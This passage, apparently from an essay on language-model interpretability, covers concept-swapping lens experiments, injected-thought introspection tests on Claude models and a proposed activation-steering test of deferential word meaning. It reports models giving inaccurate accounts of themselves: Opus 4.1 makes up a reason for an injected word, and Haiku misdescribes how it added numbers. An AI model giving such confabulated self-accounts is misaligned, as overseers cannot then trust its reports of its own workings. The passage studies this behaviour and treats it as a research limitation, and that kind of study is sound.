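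Other swaps involved ideas that the model used without writing them down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders, then to eight. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became six. In a set of 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

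One example involved a policy, which is closer to an intention about usage. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, told the model that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Before the model answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping them reversed the choice. A tester could use the same method in the letter game to look for a state that corresponds to following the group rather than one's partner. She should avoid naming either policy in the prompt, because the model could copy it from there.

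Another experiment gives a reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and changed the name of the language in its internal state while it read a question about the passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

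So the state that determined what the model said about the language did not determine which language it wrote. This may also be true of people, who can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. But a tester who finds a state corresponding to "I am using this word as everyone does" still cannot assume that that state guides how the model uses the word.

Models also appear to be able to report only a small part of what they represent. Gurnee and colleagues split the patterns for various concepts into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a pattern's variance. Yet swapping that part alone brought the intended word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when swapping the remainder.

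The lens has one vector for each token, so the entry for "bat" can show that a model is ready to write "bat" but not whether the word would refer to the animal or the sports equipment. Other highly ranked words, such as "cave" or "cricket", might indicate which. An invented word like "medo" could also be a problem, because the tokenizer may split it and the basic lens handles only single tokens.

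Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. The company published outside comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The contributors include Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, which is closer to thorough peer review than to replication. *J-Space*, an explainer from outside the company, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. The example shows that the technique can work elsewhere, but the explainer does not repeat the experiments on planned rhymes or on Spanish passages.

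### Putting a word in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can tell a word it was planning to write from one it was not. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Before it could reply, he entered an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

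A model could work out that it had not meant "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging the word an unlikely response, or its answer could depend on what it had been about to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey made a pattern for "bread" by recording the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He added this pattern to the model's states over the original sentence, before the false reply, and left the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to say that it had meant "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

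Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 sentence-word pairs. He compared the results with trials in which he added either no pattern or the pattern for some other word. The matching pattern significantly reduced how often the model called its reply an accident, but only when he added it in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it after the false reply, over the question about whether the model had meant that reply, had no similar effect. A model with an added pattern could still copy out the sentence, so the pattern had not simply overwritten what the model had read. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

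The scoring favored the view that models accept the word. If a model first said it had meant the word and then backtracked, Lindsey did not count the response as calling the word an accident. In his "bread" example, Opus 4.1 backtracked because its explanation was so strange.

The model was wrong when it said that it had meant "bread", because Lindsey had chosen the word, but its claim did depend on a state from before the word appeared. Lindsey uses "intention" to mean the model's prediction of what it will output next, and the simplest mechanism he suggests checks whether the output fits that prediction. A phone keyboard could make a similar check by comparing the word its owner typed with the word it had predicted, but nobody would conclude that the phone had intended the predicted word. The experiment is therefore evidence that some models keep track of what they were likely to say. An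 intention might need this ability, but a much simpler device could also have it.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a thought into their processing and asked whether they noticed one. He inserted patterns for 50 random words. Lindsey reports that Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the right concept in about 20% of trials when he used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to notice one.

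The failures varied. In one trial, the inserted concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. In another, it noticed "amphitheaters" only after writing the word. Very strong inserted patterns dominated its answers or made them incoherent.

These rates make a positive report much more informative than a denial. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a report that names the right concept is at least six times as likely when a concept has been inserted as when none has. A denial lowers the odds of an insertion by only about a fifth. If models report their own intentions with similar reliability, which nobody has shown, a tester should give little weight to a model's statement that it has no intentions.

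The models also needed to be told about the experiment. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Models that had not been trained to be assistants reported an inserted concept no more often than they reported one when none had been inserted.

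Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a wide range of prompts. They conclude that the ability comes largely from this later training, since it was strongest when the model was playing its trained assistant. Lindsey is a co-author, so this follow-up is not an independent replication. If their conclusion is right, a tester may get different self-reports from the same network depending on which character it is playing.

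A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* objects that the framing confuses introspective awareness with detecting a signal from outside. The objection has some merit, since a person who notices a ringing in her ears has not learned anything about her aims. Lindsey accepts that inserted patterns do not occur in training, so the experiments may misrepresent what models can do in ordinary conversation. The results with "bread" are somewhat less open to the objection, because models disowned the false reply even when he had inserted nothing into their internal states.

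### What a self-report is worth

Asking a model what it intends would be much easier than examining its internal states. Arguing against Koch, Wheeler writes that ChatGPT is "quite explicit" that its builders did not make it to apply words as its training texts do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reprints the exchanges in an appendix, where Wheeler also asks ChatGPT why it should be accurate about its own workings when it makes mistakes about other things. ChatGPT replies that it is reproducing published facts about language models, not inspecting its internal states, and recommends treating its self-descriptions as the testimony of a well-read agent that cannot introspect.

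This reply is plausible, since published descriptions of how developers train networks would be enough to produce the answers Wheeler received. But those descriptions do not settle whether training preserves what names refer to, which is what Koch and Wheeler disagree about. Elsewhere in the appendix, Wheeler suggests to ChatGPT that a connection with human writers might matter, and it agrees, answering that its words inherit their reference from human sources. This is close to Koch's view, so ChatGPT supported each side in turn.

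A model can also describe its own workings incorrectly when the published descriptions do not cover the case. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features produced an estimate near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A person might have done the sum that way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from people's accounts.

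Suppose a model writes that by "Napoleon" it meant the emperor. Most writers who use the name mean him, so the statement would usually fit the text even if the model had not consulted any internal state to produce it. The statement is evidence of what the model meant only if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different statement.

A model's self-report must also depend on its internal state through a path inside the network. A model that has just written about Waterloo can infer from its own answer that it was talking about the emperor Napoleon, but so can the user. Lindsey excludes such cases from what he calls introspective awareness. He also requires the model to represent the state as one of its own, rather than just write the word that the state makes more likely. He says his experiments give only indirect evidence of such representation.

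Lindsey quotes a definition by Song and colleagues under which introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider with no special knowledge could use with as little computation. To check this, a tester could give the conversation to a second model and ask what the first one meant by "Napoleon". If the second model's answers are as accurate as the first model's own reports, the tester has learned nothing extra from those reports.

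A researcher who compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of that behaviour should choose a second model as similar to the first as possible. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, and took this as a sign of privileged access. But Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, so a model's advantage in predicting itself could come from similarity alone.

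A self-report may depend on an internal state other than the one it is supposed to describe, so showing that it depends on some internal state is not enough to confirm it. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the states that models can put into words while several Claude models described their stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but in a more detached and mechanical way. The same happened when they described the experience of an imaginary person waiting by the phone for bad news. Their reports about themselves therefore depended on states that also helped them write about other people's inner lives. Similarly, a model's statement about what it meant could depend on a state representing what a typical speaker would have meant.

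### Comparing common use with stipulated use

None of these experiments tests for a deferential intention. A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" has selected a word, but someone who privately used "rabbit" for hares could plan the same line. She differs from other speakers because her own usage, not the community's, settles what her word stands for. A tester needs to find an internal state that varies with whose usage settles the meaning while the word stays the same.

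The aardvark's owner provides suitable material. In one conversation, she says that "Napoleon" will stand for her aardvark and not for the emperor. In another, she says that it will stand for the emperor and not for her aardvark. The tester then asks whether Napoleon liked baths, and records the model's internal state just before it answers. She does the same with several hundred other words and subtracts one average from the other:

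v = average state under stipulated use − average state under common use.

If the tester took this difference from "Napoleon" alone, it would mostly reflect how aardvarks differ from emperors. She should therefore use stipulations that shift the topic in every direction, such as "badger" for a general and "bread" for a river, so that differences of topic cancel out. She should also vary the order in which the owner mentions the two meanings. In some of the common-use conversations, nobody should mention what the word means, because people normally follow common usage without being told to. If v distinguished the two uses only after an explicit instruction, it would reflect the instruction.

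The next step is to test v on words that played no part in calculating it. In a conversation where "Napoleon" stands for the aardvark, the tester subtracts a multiple of v from the model's states up to the point where it begins to reply:

h′ = h − αv.

She then lets the model continue without further interference and makes two copies of the conversation. In the first, she asks what Napoleon ate for breakfast, which shows how the model uses the name. In the second, she asks the question about baths and allows only "yes" or "no", then asks which Napoleon the model meant. She compares its explanation with one from an unaltered conversation in which the model gave the same one-word answer. The visible text is identical in both conversations, so a difference between the explanations cannot come from rereading it.

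| After the change | Explanation switches to the emperor | Explanation stays with the aardvark |
|---|---|---|
| Use switches to the emperor | One state may lie behind both | The explanation probably comes from the owner's instruction, as Haiku's account of its sum came from school arithmetic |
| Use stays with the aardvark | The state affects reports but not use, as in the Spanish passages | The state has no role in either, or the change was too weak |

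Suppose the tester tries 200 words, and use switches for 120 of them and explanation for 120. If the two effects were unrelated, both would switch for about 72 words (60% of 60% of 200). If both switched for 110, this would suggest that they depend on the same state. But the overlap could also arise because some words are easier to disturb than others. To allow for this, the tester should increase α gradually and check whether use and explanation switch at about the same value of α for each word.

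Several controls come from Lindsey's experiments. Subtracting a random vector of the same size should not have this effect, nor should subtracting v only after the model has answered. The tester should also ask the model to repeat the owner's instruction. If it no longer can, the subtraction has probably damaged its record of the conversation rather than changed which usage it follows.

Another control separates the model's own standard from its knowledge of other people's usage. The tester asks what the owner's sister, who knows the pet, would mean by "Napoleon". If the change affected only the model's own usage, the model would still correctly answer that she means the pet. If the model answers that she means the emperor, v probably represents how people in general use the name.

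Even if all of this worked, the model might be treating common usage as a default without deferring to anyone. Kipper and Soysal's definition suggests a test, because it requires a speaker to adjust what she says when she gets information about the people she defers to. The tester can set up two conversations using the canal keepers' word "medo". In one, the model uses the word as the keepers do. In the other, the user has stipulated that it covers every lock gate on the canal. In both, the tester then gives the model the pages in which the keepers refuse to call iron gates "medos". A model that defers to the keepers should stop applying the word to iron gates, while a model that follows the stipulation should continue to do so.

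The tester then repeats both conversations but, before the new pages arrive, adds v to the model's states in the first and subtracts it in the second. If v captures which usage the model defers to, the responses should swap. The model in the first conversation should now ignore the keepers' pages, and the model in the second should correct itself and say, if asked, that it had been wrong about what "medo" meant.
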